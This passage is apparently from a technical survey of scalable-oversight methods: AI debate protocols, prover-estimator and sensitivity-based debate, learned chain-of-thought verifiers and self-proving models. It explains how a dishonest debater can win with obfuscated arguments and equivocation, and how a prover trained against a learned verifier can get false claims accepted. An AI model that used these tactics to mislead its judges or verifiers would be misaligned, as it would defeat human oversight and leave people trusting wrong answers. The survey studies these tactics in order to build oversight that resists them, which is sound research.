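The honest debaters in the theorems can query the judge without limit. In practice, they are models that predict what a person would say, and only V's questions reach real people. If the judge always gives the same answer to the same question, an honest debater can lose because of one wrong prediction. Suppose A argues for a true claim and predicts each of a lawyer's 1,000 verdicts with 99% accuracy. A makes about ten mistakes on average, and if its errors are independent, its chance of making none is about 1 in 23,000. B wins if it finds any of these mistakes, even if A's final answer is right, because the outcome depends only on whether the disputed step is correct.

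The protocol for a noisy judge allows very little error at the published constants. In the caffeine example, A's estimate of 75% passes only if V measures a share between about 74.8% and 75.2%. An honest model that was off by one percentage point would almost certainly lose. Brown-Cohen and colleagues ask whether debaters could work with only approximate knowledge of the judge, but leave the question open.

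The judge may also be wrong. The theorems treat the oracle's answers as correct by definition, so they allow the liar to win on a question that most people get wrong. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* proposes a protocol for a judge who errs on at most a fraction ε of questions, without anyone knowing which. Bob may change some of the judge's answers, and Alice wins only if her argument survives those changes. With unlimited debaters, she can win exactly when she has an argument that is robust to that share of errors. In a comment on the proposal, Wei Dai asked how anyone could measure ε, since many of the questions that matter have no independent source of correct answers.

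### Transcripts too long to write

A must also be able to write out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge. In *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, Brown-Cohen and Irving argue that human judgement and an AI model's reasoning are both computations, so each should be able to simulate the other with at most a polynomial slowdown. A version of the argument that people can check should therefore exist.

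A polynomial slowdown can be very large. If a model reaches its answer in 10,000 steps and the human version takes the square of that, the transcript has 100 million steps. Brown-Cohen and Irving give the example of a model that has learned an efficient rule of thumb from its training data. Justifying the rule to a person might take an argument about as long as the data, in which case the honest debater's polynomial running time would not help in practice.

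One remedy is to let A argue in the large steps the model uses. B disputes one of them, A breaks only that step into smaller ones, and they continue until a person can judge the disputed step. If there are 10,000 large steps and each expands into 10,000 smaller ones, A writes out 20,000 steps instead of 100 million. But B has to know which large step to dispute, and an efficient B may be certain that one of them is false without being able to find it.

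## Flaws that neither debater can find

Irving and others warned that an honest debater could lose because it couldn't find the flaw in a false argument. This began to look like a serious obstacle in 2020, after a team at OpenAI tried out debate with people.

### Physics debates between people

In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe experiments in which two people who understood physics stood in for expert AI models, and a judge who did not understand physics stood in for the human overseer. One debater honestly defended the right answer, and the other defended a wrong one. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need little mathematics. One question was what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes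 of reading. It set the target this high because a small improvement over a baseline would not have shown the clear, systematic advantage for honesty it was looking for.

The first judges were online crowd workers, who rushed. The team then tried very capable judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on each debate, but the results were still unreliable. Dishonest debaters ignored questions, pretended not to understand them, and kept repeating the most persuasive part of their case. The team responded with a stricter format in which each debater broke their claim into a few subclaims and the next round dealt with only one of the disputed subclaims. This repeated until the judge had only a very narrow question to decide.

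Dishonest debaters then exploited ambiguity. One argued that when air escapes from a floating iceberg, the iceberg's displacement increases, so water spills out of the tub. The displacement of the ice alone does increase, but water spills only if the displacement of ice and air together increases, which it doesn't. The debater switched between the two meanings of "displacement" depending on which part of the argument was challenged. Barnes and colleagues responded to this tactic with cross-examination, which they found promising in several practical examples.

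Arguments that neither side fully understood remained a problem. In one debate, about how far water squirts from two pipes, Barnes played both sides. Without friction, the water has to squirt equally far from both, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But a dishonest debater could apply Bernoulli's principle, which relates the pressure in a fluid to its speed, and conclude that one pipe squirts farther. Barnes was fairly sure this argument was wrong but couldn't find the mistake. Under the team's rules, an argument stands if the opponent can't point to a flaw.

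### A number that both sides know is not prime

Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, call this an obfuscated argument and illustrate it with prime numbers. A quick test can show that a number isn't prime without finding its factors. For example, if an odd number n is prime, dividing 2ⁿ⁻¹ by n leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing 2⁹⁰ by 91 leaves 64, so 91 isn't prime, but this calculation doesn't reveal that 91 is 7 × 13. A refined version, the Miller–Rabin test, is fast even for numbers with hundreds of digits, but nobody knows a polynomial-time method for factoring such numbers on an ordinary computer.

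Suppose N is a 617-digit product of two secret primes of similar size. Alice claims N is prime. She argues that it has no factor in the lower part of the range up to √N and none in the upper part, and she places the dividing point so that, as far as either debater can tell, the factor is equally likely to be in each. Bob has run the test, so he knows one of these claims is false, but he can only guess which to dispute. Alice then divides the disputed part in the same way. If each division halves the range, about 17 million numbers are left after 1,000 rounds, few enough for the judge's computer to try them all. It finds a factor only if Bob guessed right every time, which has a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰.

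Bob could instead present a proof that the test is reliable. But Alice can reply that some step in his proof must be wrong, although she doesn't know which, just as Bob said about her argument. If the judge checks any step of Bob's proof, it will be correct, but so will almost any step of Alice's argument.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular trick would defeat debate in practice. Bob could explain that checking the proof of a primality test is much easier than factoring, so failing to find a mistake in his proof is stronger evidence. In the physics debates, they saw no comparable way to tell the two kinds of argument apart.

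### Why the team found no fix

Barnes and Christiano describe a general recipe for making arguments whose flaws neither debater can find. A debater defending a false answer chooses a related subclaim that would probably be true if the answer were right and has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater asserts the subclaim, argues that it supports the answer, and repeats the process.

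The recipe is exact in formal logic. To defend a false statement F, Alice picks a statement A that the opponent can't decide, and claims both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these claims is false. If A is true, it is the second. If A is false, it is the first, because an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. Alice can split the false claim by the same method without knowing which it is. After 20 levels there are about a million claims, and only one of them is false.

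For every physics question they studied, Barnes and Christiano thought they could construct a dishonest argument of this kind that looked like an honest one. They considered two features that might distinguish obfuscated arguments, but honest arguments can have both. An obfuscated argument doesn't reflect how the debater arrived at the answer, but honest experts often rely on intuition and also have to construct a different argument for a layperson. Obfuscated arguments are also long and collapse if any step fails, as honest ones can be and do. One honest argument had about 30 claims with less than half of it written out, and the largest disagreement about any claim at the bottom was between roughly 100% and 96%. Judges often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim to side with the honest debater, which is hard for someone who knows little physics.

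The evidence from these debates consists of worked examples and the judgement of a small group of researchers, who debated while they were designing the rules. It shows that skilled people could find such arguments when they looked for them, but not how often trained models would. Barnes and Christiano concluded that an argument deserves trust only if random checking would find a flaw when the conclusion is wrong, either because the argument is small enough or because the conclusion would be wrong only if the argument had many flaws.

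### Equal limits can favour the liar

If both debaters had unlimited computing power, Bob would factor N and win. When both are efficient, Alice wins even though she knows no more than he does, because she can choose the dividing points with almost no work, while Bob has to factor N to refute her. Limiting the prover's computing power protects the verifier in an argument system. But in a debate the verifier relies on the honest debater to find the flaw, so limiting both debaters' computing power also takes away some of the verifier's protection.

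Barnes and colleagues show that the same thing can happen when debaters count. Suppose Alice's count of the primes in a very large range is 1,000 too high, and the debaters can only estimate the count until they have halved the range 30 times. She divides the excess evenly, so the count for each half is about 500 too high, then 250, and so on. Bob's estimates are too rough to show where the errors are, so he picks halves at random. After 30 rounds the expected excess is about one millionth, so Alice's count for the piece the judge finally checks is almost certainly right.

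With unlimited debaters, debate can solve problems in NEXP. With polynomial-time debaters, Barnes and Christiano expect it to be reliable essentially only for problems in MA, whose true statements have short proofs that an efficient randomized verifier can check. Doubly-efficient debate works because one debater, Alice, has to write out the whole argument. Researchers had hoped that debaters could explore a small part of a much longer argument.

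*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes one attempt to rescue that hope. Bob multiplies two primes of his own choosing and asks a fresh copy of Alice whether the product has a factor in a certain range. The copy can't tell this number from N. If it denies that there is a factor in the range when Bob knows there is one, he can move the debate to that false claim and win. But Bob has to make up problems that he already knows the answer to. For some problems built on hash functions, making up a solved example is as hard as solving one that somebody else has set.

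### Betting on where the error is

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, no longer require Bob to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, breaks a claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, only says how likely each one is to be true, and Alice has to show that he is wrong. The protocol goes as follows:

1. Alice answers the question yes or no. Bob states the probability p that the answer is yes.
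2. Alice says whether p is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into q subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true or false together.
4. A trusted random draw from Bob's probabilities marks each subclaim true or false. An agreed rule combines these marks into a verdict on the main claim, 1 for true and 0 for false.
5. If Alice said that p was too low, she receives the verdict minus p. If she said it was too high, she receives p minus the verdict. If she said it was about right, she receives nothing. Bob's reward is always the opposite of hers.
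6. Alice picks one subclaim. Bob's probability for it becomes the new p, and the two repeat the process from step 2.
7. In the last round, a person judges the remaining claim, and this judgement replaces the random verdict.

Later rounds carry more weight. Alice also gets a small initial reward if a random draw from Bob's first probability agrees with her answer.

To see how this deals with obfuscation, suppose Alice falsely claims that N is prime and divides the range up to √N into 1,000 intervals that are equally likely to contain the factor. Bob gives her main claim a probability of zero. He gives each subclaim "no factor here" a probability of 99.9%, because he says that exactly one interval contains a factor and that each is equally likely to. These estimates are consistent. Alice picks an interval and says that Bob's figure is too low. She gains 0.001 the 999 times in 1,000 that she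 is right and loses 0.999 the one time she is wrong, so her average gain is exactly zero. She could improve it only if she had some idea of where the factor lies.

*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) compares judging an argument with flaws that neither debater can find to reviewing a program that puts all its logic into one giant function. The program is probably full of bugs, though even its author may not know where they are. A reviewer can reasonably give it a low probability of being correct without pointing to a faulty line.

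### What an honest Alice needs

The protocol also has to reward Alice when she is right, which requires her argument to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if the verdict drawn from Bob's estimates is wrong with probability at most ρε whenever his probability for each subclaim is within ε of the truth.

Suppose ρ is 4 and Alice correctly answers yes, but Bob puts the probability at 60%, which is 40 percentage points too low. If his estimates for the subclaims are consistent with 60%, at least one must be off by at least 10 points, and Alice picks the worst. In the next round, at least one estimate must be off by at least 2.5 points. His errors can shrink by at most a factor of four per round, while each round counts four times as much as the one before. By the time a person judges the last claim, Bob has lost more than he gained by starting with a false estimate.

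Let d be the number of rounds in which Alice breaks a claim down. If she can answer every subclaim correctly and her argument is ρ-stable, she can secure an average reward of at least ρ⁻⁽ᵈ⁺¹⁾ against any Bob, however powerful. For dishonest play, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for every strategy Alice might use there is a Bob who keeps her average reward to at most

$$\frac{\Pr[\text{Alice's answer is right}]}{\rho^{\,d+1}}+\eta .$$

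The average is over a fixed distribution of questions, and η is a margin that the analyst chooses. This bound holds even if Alice's argument is unstable or full of subclaims that nobody can answer. Bob can be a circuit of size

$$O\!\left(\frac{q\,2^{3q}\,n\,d^2}{\eta^2}\right),$$

where n is the length of a claim and each gate may run Alice's strategy once.

In the proof, Bob starts by giving every combination of answers the same probability. Whenever a short calculation that consults Alice can distinguish his predictions from the truth by more than a small margin on average, he adjusts his probabilities in the direction it indicates. He needs only a limited number of adjustments, after which no such calculation can do so. Alice's own choices of subclaim and direction are such calculations, so they can't give her an advantage either. But every adjustment requires the true answers, so nobody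 could carry out the procedure. The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists, and training would have to produce him some other way.

This guarantee is weaker than statistical soundness in two ways. It concerns an average over many questions, so Alice may get away with a lie on a particular one. Bob's strategy also depends on Alice's, whereas in doubly-efficient debate a single honest strategy works against every liar. In prover-estimator debate, Bob needs somewhat more computing power than the particular Alice he faces, and he has to know what she knows. In the discussion under Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Irving said that if Alice were a stronger model than Bob or a very different one, we should expect her to find arguments that he couldn't defend against.

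"Somewhat more" refers to how Bob's compute grows. Suppose an argument has five subclaims per step, five levels and claims of 1,000 bits. If the rule is a majority vote on subclaims that are all true, ρ is 5/3. With η at 5% of the honest reward, and ignoring the constant factor, the bound on Bob's circuit is about 750 trillion gates, while the whole argument has only 3,125 claims at the bottom. For a fixed number of subclaims per step, the bound grows roughly like ρ²ᵈ and the size of the full tree like qᵈ. The theorem therefore guarantees a saving in compute only for very long arguments, and only if ρ² is smaller than q. Bob might need far less compute in practice, since the bound is only an upper limit.

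### Errors that occur together

The definition of stability above comes from the July 2026 version of the paper, which corrects the 2025 original. The original definition limited the error in each conditional probability, meaning Bob's estimate for one subclaim given the answers to the earlier ones. The corrected definition limits only the error in each subclaim's overall, or marginal, probability.

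Suppose that 99 studies all support a claim, the majority decides, and Bob may be off by one percentage point on each. Under the original definition, each study had at most a 1% chance of being wrong even if the earlier ones were wrong, so the chance that 50 were wrong was practically zero. Under the corrected definition, Bob can say there is a 1.98% chance that a random group of 50 studies is wrong, and that otherwise all 99 are right. Each study then has a 1% chance of being wrong, but the majority is wrong 1.98% of the time. Alice can challenge only one study at a time, and Bob's error on each is only one point.

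The correction rules out an important way of making arguments stable. The 2025 version used majority votes over independent evidence to make errors shrink from one level to the next. But if Bob can make his errors coincide, ρ is at least 1 for any rule whose result can change. Voting also no longer stabilizes an argument that needs all of its steps. If 20 claims must all be true and each has the unanimous support of 99 pieces of evidence, ρ is about 40 when the whole argument is treated as a single step, compared with 20 for the claims without the votes.

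Honest Alice's reward therefore shrinks as the argument gets deeper. With ρ = 4 and five levels, it is 1/4,096, on a scale where the last round is worth up to 1. Brown-Cohen and colleagues estimate that a useful training signal takes about ρᵈ debates, or roughly a thousand here. Ordinary recursive debate would need about qᵈ debates against a liar that splits every claim into q equally doubtful subclaims.

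In the discussion under the 2025 post, Barnes praised the formal work but didn't think it should change people's minds much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. A protocol can always avoid being fooled by refusing every argument that might be obfuscated. The difficulty Barnes and Christiano had described was how to avoid being fooled without also refusing honest arguments that are long and need every step. Prover-estimator debate doesn't reliably reward those arguments, so in Barnes's view it leaves the original examples unsolved. Irving agreed and hoped for more experiments with human participants.

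### Letting Bob reject fragile arguments

The corrected form of stability turned out to be fractional block sensitivity, a quantity complexity theorists already knew. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) used this in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* to design a simpler protocol with a stronger guarantee.

In their example, an AI agent has written a social science paper, and Alice defends one of its modelling assumptions. The assumption counts as justified if a majority of 99 published studies are correct and support it. Alice claims that 66 do. If the assumption is unjustified, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of her 66 claims are false. Without knowing which claims are false, Bob can pick one of the 66 at random and have at least a 17 in 66 chance, about one in four, of picking a false one.

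For other rules, Bob may have to favour some subclaims over others. Call a set of answers sensitive if reversing all of them would change the result. Bob gives each subclaim i a weight tᵢ so that every sensitive set has a total weight of at least 1, and he makes the sum of all the weights as small as he can. This smallest sum is the fractional block sensitivity of Alice's answers:

$$\rho=\min\Big\{\sum_i t_i \;:\; t_i\ge 0 \text{ and } \sum_{i\in S}t_i\ge 1 \text{ for every sensitive set } S\Big\}.$$

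In the example, every sensitive set includes at least 17 of the 66 supporting studies, so a weight of 1/17 on each of the 66 is enough, and ρ is 66/17, or about 4.

The protocol fixes a maximum for ρ in advance. At each level, Alice breaks the current claim into subclaims and commits to an answer for each, and these answers must add up to her answer for that claim. Bob computes ρ. If it is above the maximum, Alice loses immediately. Otherwise, he picks a subclaim with probability proportional to its weight, and the debate moves to that subclaim. After d levels, a person judges the remaining claim, and Alice wins if her answer was right.

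The soundness proof takes only a few lines. Suppose that Alice's answer to the current claim is false, and let S be the set of subclaims she has answered wrongly. Correcting all of them would change the result, so S is sensitive and has a total weight of at least 1. All the weights together add up to at most ρ, so Bob picks a subclaim in S with probability at least 1/ρ. Alice then has another false answer to defend. The same applies at each of the d levels, and she loses with probability at least

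$$\rho^{-d}.$$

This argument does not depend on Alice's computing power or how she chose her subclaims, so it holds against every liar and for every question. The protocol therefore has statistical soundness, although a single run leaves a large error. Honest Alice wins every run if she can answer all the subclaims she uses and her arguments stay below the maximum. Bob needs only random numbers and an understanding of how the argument fits together.

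With a maximum of 4 and five levels, Bob is guaranteed only about a 1 in 1,024 chance of catching a lie in each run. But honest Alice never loses, so a single loss exposes a liar, and over 4,700 runs Bob catches a lie with probability 99%. The full tree has 99⁵, or about 9.5 billion, claims at the bottom, roughly two million times the number of runs. The following table compares other arguments with 99 subclaims at each of five levels.

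| Rule and Alice's answers | False answers needed to change the result | ρ | Minimum chance of catching a lie in one run | Runs for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, 99 of 99 true | 50 | 2.0 | 1 in 30 | 140 |
| Majority, 66 of 99 true | 17 | about 4 | 1 in 1,024 | 4,700 |
| Majority, 60 of 99 true | 11 | 5.5 | 1 in 4,800 | 22,000 |
| Majority, 50 of 99 true | 1 | 50 | 1 in 312 million | 1.4 billion |
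| All must be true | 1 | 99 | 1 in 9.5 billion | 44 billion |

In the last row, ρ equals the number of subclaims, so checking the whole tree would be quicker than running the protocol. Parity has the same problem. The robust computations Chen and colleagues consider have a low ρ. Li and colleagues point out that these computations are a special case in which Bob can give every answer the same weight.

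These figures assume the judge never makes a mistake. If the judge wrongly rejects one correct claim in 1,000, honest Alice loses about one run in 1,000, roughly as often as a liar who loses one in 1,024. She would get through 4,700 runs without a loss less than 1% of the time. The judge's error rate has to be well below ρ⁻ᵈ, so a deeper protocol needs a more accurate judge as well as more computation.

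### Why no protocol of this kind can do much better

Li and colleagues also prove that about ρᵈ questions are unavoidable if human judgement is a black box. They treat Bob and the judge as a single checker, which sees the whole tree of claims and can exchange any number of messages with Alice. If the true answers have sensitivity ρ at every step and the questions at the bottom are all different, a checker that is right with probability 99% must ask at least 0.98ρᵈ of them. For ρ = 4 and five levels, that is about 1,000 questions, compared with the protocol's 4,700.

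The proof resembles the one for parity. One can choose a random set of bottom-level answers so that reversing the whole set changes the final result, but any given answer is in the set with probability at most ρ⁻ᵈ. A checker that asks m questions therefore asks about an answer in the set, and can notice the change, with probability at most mρ⁻ᵈ.

The bound includes both Bob's predictions of human judgement and the questions that reach a person. In doubly-efficient debate, the judge answers only one question, but for a tree like this Bob has to work through about qᵈ claims to find that question. The lower bound therefore applies to the debaters' work even when the judge has little to do.

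When every step of an argument must be true, ρ equals q and the bound comes to nearly the whole tree. Barnes and Christiano had worried about such arguments, which include mathematical proofs and many other honest arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest asking debaters for machine-checked proofs of the mathematical parts and using debate for claims that rest on many pieces of evidence. That would leave out long chains of informal reasoning, such as the honest arguments in the physics debates.

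Barnes suggests looking for a protocol that can recognise when debaters could find a flaw if there were one. Experienced mathematicians can often see quickly whether a proposed lemma is true, and nobody has found a way to use that ability to factor N. Li and colleagues likewise ask whether a protocol could use Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice. Their lower bound would not apply if the checker could use the internal structure of human judgement, as sum-check uses the structure of a formula, but they consider this implausible because it would require reading the code that people's judgement runs on.

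## Guarantees for verifiers learned from examples

The protocols so far assume a verifier that follows a known procedure or can ask a judge whose answers are right by definition. A learned verifier has only its training examples. Learning theory can sometimes guarantee that a learner given enough random examples will probably find an approximately correct rule. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to verifiers that read reasoning step by step.

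In their model, each problem x comes with a proposed solution, or trace, of up to T steps. The verifier reads the problem and the steps so far, and decides whether the latest step follows. It accepts the trace if it approves every step, and otherwise reports the first step it rejects. The learner chooses a verifier from a class H of candidates, and the main theorems assume that one candidate, h\*, is always right.

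### Traces like those in training

The weaker of their two main guarantees concerns a distribution D of problems and traces, such as the solutions one model writes to a collection of exercises. The learner sees m examples, each marked as correct or labelled with its first faulty step, and outputs any candidate that gets all of them right. With probability at least 1 − δ, this candidate errs on at most a fraction ε of new traces from D, provided that

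$$m \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\epsilon}\Big(\ln|H|+\ln\frac{1}{\delta}\Big).$$

The guarantee holds because a candidate that errs on more than a fraction ε of traces gets m random ones all right with probability at most (1 − ε)ᵐ. There are at most |H| such candidates, so the chance that any of them gets all m right is at most |H|(1 − ε)ᵐ, which is below δ for this m. With ε and δ both at 1%, the learner needs about 1,840 labelled traces for a million candidates and about 690 more for a billion.

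A neural network with a billion 16-bit weights has 2 to the power of 16 billion candidate settings, for which the formula requires about 1.1 trillion traces. Networks such as those in *LeanPRM* do well with far fewer examples, but this bound doesn't explain why. Balcan and colleagues also prove a bound for infinite classes that replaces ln|H| with log T times the class's VC dimension, a measure of its flexibility.

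The guarantee no longer holds once the traces stop coming from the distribution D, and the verifier's own feedback can cause this. When the verifier flags a model's seventh step as wrong and the model rewrites it, the new trace comes from a different distribution. Choosing the best of 300 samples also changes the distribution.

### Every trace on most problems

For the stronger guarantee, D is a distribution over problems only. Write g(x) for the set of correct traces for problem x. With probability at least 1 − δ over the training set, the learned verifier h must satisfy

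$$\Pr_{x\sim D}\big[\text{for every trace }\tau:\; h\text{ accepts }\tau \text{ if and only if } \tau\in g(x)\big]\;\ge\;1-\epsilon .$$

The phrase "for every trace" makes the definition cover all provers, because a prover in this model can only submit traces. If h rejects every faulty trace for x, it is sound on x against a prover with unlimited computing power, even one that has studied the verifier's weights. A verifier can meet the weaker guarantee with 1% error and still accept at least one faulty trace for every problem, as long as D rarely produces those traces.

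However, this guarantee assumes that the prover cannot choose the problem. Statistical soundness covers every false statement, and the verifier can reduce the error by repeating the protocol with fresh randomness. A learned verifier may fail on 1% of problems, and it fails on the same ones every time, so a prover that can pick one of them will always fool it.

The stronger guarantee needs no more training problems than the weaker one needs traces, again about 1,840 in the example, but each problem supplies much more information. A gold-standard reasoner provides all its correct traces, at most k of them, and the learner arranges them in a tree that branches where they differ. At each point in the tree, the learner adds a faulty-step example for every possible step that leaves the tree. Any faulty trace leaves the tree at some step, and the learner has a label for that step. A candidate that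 gets all the examples for a problem right is therefore sound on that problem against every trace, and the short proof above works with problems in place of traces. With three correct traces of 20 steps and 1,000 possible steps at each point, a single problem yields up to 60,000 examples.

### The assumptions applied to prose

A thousand possible steps might be enough for a sliding-tile puzzle. But if a step consists of 50 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 10²³⁵ possible steps. This number is finite and does not appear in the bound for a finite class, so 1,840 problems would still be enough in principle. In practice, no learner can check that a candidate rejects 10²³⁵ wrong steps at each point in a tree. If the learner samples some of them, the guarantee covers only steps like those in the sample, and a cheating prover can search for the others.

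Listing all the correct traces is also unrealistic. If each of 20 steps has three acceptable wordings, one proof has about 3.5 billion correct traces. A trainer who lists only one teaches the verifier to reject the rest, because the definition treats everything outside g(x) as faulty. A verifier that accepts so few traces would also contain enough information to produce the solution. Anyone could try each of 1,000 possible steps until the verifier accepted one, repeat this for each later step, and have the whole 20-step solution after at most 20,000 queries. Balcan and colleagues show that when there is one gold trace and few possible steps, learning this kind of verifier is equivalent to learning to generate the solution.

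They therefore also study a learner that sees one random correct trace per problem and no faulty ones. It keeps every candidate that accepts all the training traces, and it accepts a new trace only if all these candidates do. The perfect candidate h\* is always among them, so this rule never accepts a faulty trace on any problem, however small the training set. The learner needs the examples for completeness. The table below compares the bounds for a million candidates and 99% confidence.

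| Guarantee | Training data | Sufficient number |
|---|---|---|
| At most 1% error on traces from D | traces with the first faulty step labelled | about 1,840 traces |
| No errors on any trace, for 99% of problems | every correct trace for each problem | about 1,840 problems |
| No faulty trace accepted on any problem, and at least 90% of correct traces accepted on 99% of problems | one random correct trace per problem | about 693 million traces |

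For some classes, the number in the last row must be proportional to |H|. Suppose all traces fall into a million groups and each candidate rejects exactly one group. A correct trace then rules out only one candidate. A learner that has seen at most 250,000 traces can accept half of the correct ones only if it also accepts groups it has never seen. With probability at least one third, it accepts faulty traces.

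Classes with more structure are easier to learn. If there are 30 possible axioms and each candidate verifier allows a different subset of them, there are about a billion candidates. But the learner only has to collect the axioms that appear in correct traces, so the bound grows with the number of axioms rather than the number of candidates.

The assumption that H contains a perfect verifier is the hardest to defend when the reasoning is written in prose. Suppose the candidates are eight language models, and the system accepts a trace only if every model consistent with the training data accepts it. This is sound if one of the eight never errs, but the judges in Iyengar's test missed many of the same errors. Even the correct output of h\* is unclear for a step such as "the rest follows by a standard argument", since competent readers may disagree about whether that is a valid inference.

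Balcan and colleagues also give bounds for classes without a perfect candidate. The learner can then get within ε of the best one, which takes about 380,000 problems in the running example with the constants in their proof. Under the stronger guarantee, the best candidate is the one that most often makes no error on any trace of a problem. If a network accepted a lone "{" on every problem, its share of such error-free problems would be zero however accurate it was on ordinary traces, and a guarantee of doing nearly as well as that network would be worthless.

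### Soundness mistakes and completeness mistakes

In *Verify to Amplify*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2026) do not assume that traces come from a distribution. Traces arrive one at a time, and their writer may have seen all the verifier's earlier answers. After each answer, an expert reveals the first faulty step, if there is one, and the verifier learns from it. The verifier makes a soundness mistake if it misses the first fault or places it too late, and a completeness mistake if it rejects a step that was still correct.

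The guarantee is now a limit on the number of mistakes in a sequence of any length, written by any prover, and it still requires a perfect candidate. If the verifier follows the majority of the candidates that have been right so far, each mistake eliminates at least half of them. Starting from a million candidates, it makes at most 19 mistakes, but any of them may be a soundness mistake. To never accept a faulty step, the verifier has to reject a step whenever any remaining candidate rejects it. Each mistake may then eliminate only one candidate, so the verifier can make up to 999,999 completeness mistakes.

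Allowing a few soundness mistakes reduces the total enormously. With k allowed and n candidates, the total need not exceed the largest m for which

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k+1}\binom{m}{i}\le n .$$

For a million candidates this gives:

| Soundness mistakes allowed | Maximum number of mistakes of both kinds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 999,999 |
| 1 | 1,413 |
| 2 | 181 |
| 3 | 70 |
| 18 or more | 19 |

Particular classes can behave quite differently. If each candidate rejects exactly one trace, a verifier that starts by accepting everything makes a single mistake, because the expert's correction identifies the faulty trace. Another of the paper's examples has two groups of steps. Suppose the first has 100 steps, 30 of them faulty, and the second has 10,000, one of them faulty. A perfectly sound verifier may make 10,069 mistakes. Allowing one soundness mistake lowers the total to 71. Allowing more doesn't lower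 it further until the allowance reaches 31, when the total falls to 31. For some infinite classes, the number of completeness mistakes has no finite bound unless the allowance for soundness mistakes reaches a threshold.

How many soundness mistakes to allow depends on how harmful they are compared with false rejections. With a million candidate verifiers that each reject one trace, accepting everything at first is the best policy unless one false acceptance is worse than 999,999 false rejections. A cheater with unlimited computing power can then succeed only once, but one success may be enough for its purposes. This limit also depends on an expert checking every trace, which would leave little need for a verifier.

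### Training on the search itself

*Verify to Amplify* therefore shows how to turn these limits into a guarantee for a verifier that has stopped learning. Suppose a model proposes a correct next step half the time. On its own, it completes a 20-step solution without error about once in a million attempts. If a reliable verifier filters its proposals, 16 attempts per step are more than enough to complete all 20 steps correctly 99% of the time. When the verifier rejects every proposal for a step, the system answers "I don't know".

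During training, the expert checks the proposals that arise when the model works with the current verifier. Let M_s and M_c be the maximum numbers of soundness and completeness mistakes. With enough training problems, the system gives a wrong solution on at most a fraction

$$\epsilon_s=\epsilon\,\frac{M_s}{M_s+M_c}$$

of new problems. In the example with two groups of steps, M_s can be 1 and M_c can be 70. For ε = 5%, the system is then wrong on at most 0.07% of problems. Completeness mistakes add at most 4.9 percentage points to the share of problems on which it answers "I don't know". It may also give that answer when the problem is too hard for the model.

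Searching through many proposals doesn't undermine this guarantee, because the verifier has trained on the output of the same search. Training on examples from a perfect verifier instead would weaken the guarantee. The paper constructs a model that often proposes one particular faulty step after the verifier has wrongly rejected a correct one. A perfect verifier never rejects a correct step, so its transcripts almost never contain the faulty one. A verifier trained on m of these transcripts either rejects correct steps with at least a constant probability or accepts a faulty one with probability at least proportional to n/m, where n is the number of steps in the first group. Training on the verifier's own interactions reduces the chance of accepting a faulty step to about 1/m, ignoring logarithmic factors.

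The guarantee covers one model or a fixed set of models. These may react to the verifier's answers and use any amount of computing power, but they must behave in use as they did in training. The theorem does not cover a model that has since trained against the verifier, because that model is a different prover. The paper leaves open what happens if the expert sometimes gives wrong feedback or if no candidate is perfect.

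### A learned prover and a fixed verifier

In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (2024), later published as *A Theory for Worst-Case vs. Average-Case Guarantees for LLMs* (2025), Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues train the prover rather than the verifier. Their verifier is an ordinary algorithm that a person has proved sound. A self-proving model answers a question, then uses an interactive proof to convince this verifier that the answer is right. Soundness holds for every question and against every prover, including one with unlimited computing power and access to the verifier's code.

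Classical completeness requires that some honest prover always succeeds, but a trained model will only approximate that prover. Amit and colleagues therefore use an average instead, defining a model's verifiability as the probability that the verifier accepts the model's answer to a random question from a given distribution. If the verifiability is β and the soundness error is s, the model answers at least a fraction β − s of questions correctly.

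The idea has been tested on greatest common divisors. Suppose a model answers that the greatest common divisor of 30 and 42 is 6, and sends the numbers 3 and −2 as its proof. The verifier checks that 6 divides both numbers and that 3 × 30 − 2 × 42 = 6. Any common divisor of 30 and 42 must then also divide 6, so none can be larger than 6. No wrong answer has such a proof, so the soundness error is zero.

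The model was a small transformer with 6.3 million parameters, and the numbers went up to 10,000. On 1,000 new pairs, Amit and colleagues got these results:

| Training | Correct answers | Answers with an accepted proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Answers with proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| The same, followed by reinforcement learning from the verifier's decisions | 98.9% | 78.3% |
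| Answers with proofs and intermediate steps of the calculation | 98.6% | 96.0% |

These figures describe a tiny model on one task in 2024, so they don't indicate how often current models could prove their answers. In the second row, the model gave a correct answer without a valid proof for more than a third of the pairs. A user who requires a valid proof loses those correct answers but never accepts a wrong one.

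The reinforcement learning in the third row rewarded the model whenever the verifier accepted. The same kind of reward can teach a model to fool a trained verifier. Here, about four million iterations could only teach the model to produce correct answers with valid proofs, because this verifier accepts nothing else.

So far, each task needs its own trained model and a verifier with a proof of soundness, which takes a few lines for greatest common divisors. Nobody has stated exactly what makes an argument in ordinary prose valid, so a self-proving model that judged such arguments would have no verifier to check its answers.

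## Experiments with provers trained to mislead learned verifiers

When researchers can't prove that a verifier is sound, they can train a prover to get false statements accepted and count how often it succeeds. This tests the verifier only against the provers that training finds, whereas soundness must hold against every prover, or every efficient one.

A successful attack is therefore much stronger evidence than a failed one. Suppose a training run that a university could afford produces a prover that gets false statements accepted a third of the time. The verifier's soundness error against efficient provers is then at least a third, and no later experiment can lower that bound. If the run produces no such prover, the verifier may be sound, or the search may have been too short, started from the wrong model, or failed by chance.

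### Toy tasks with small networks

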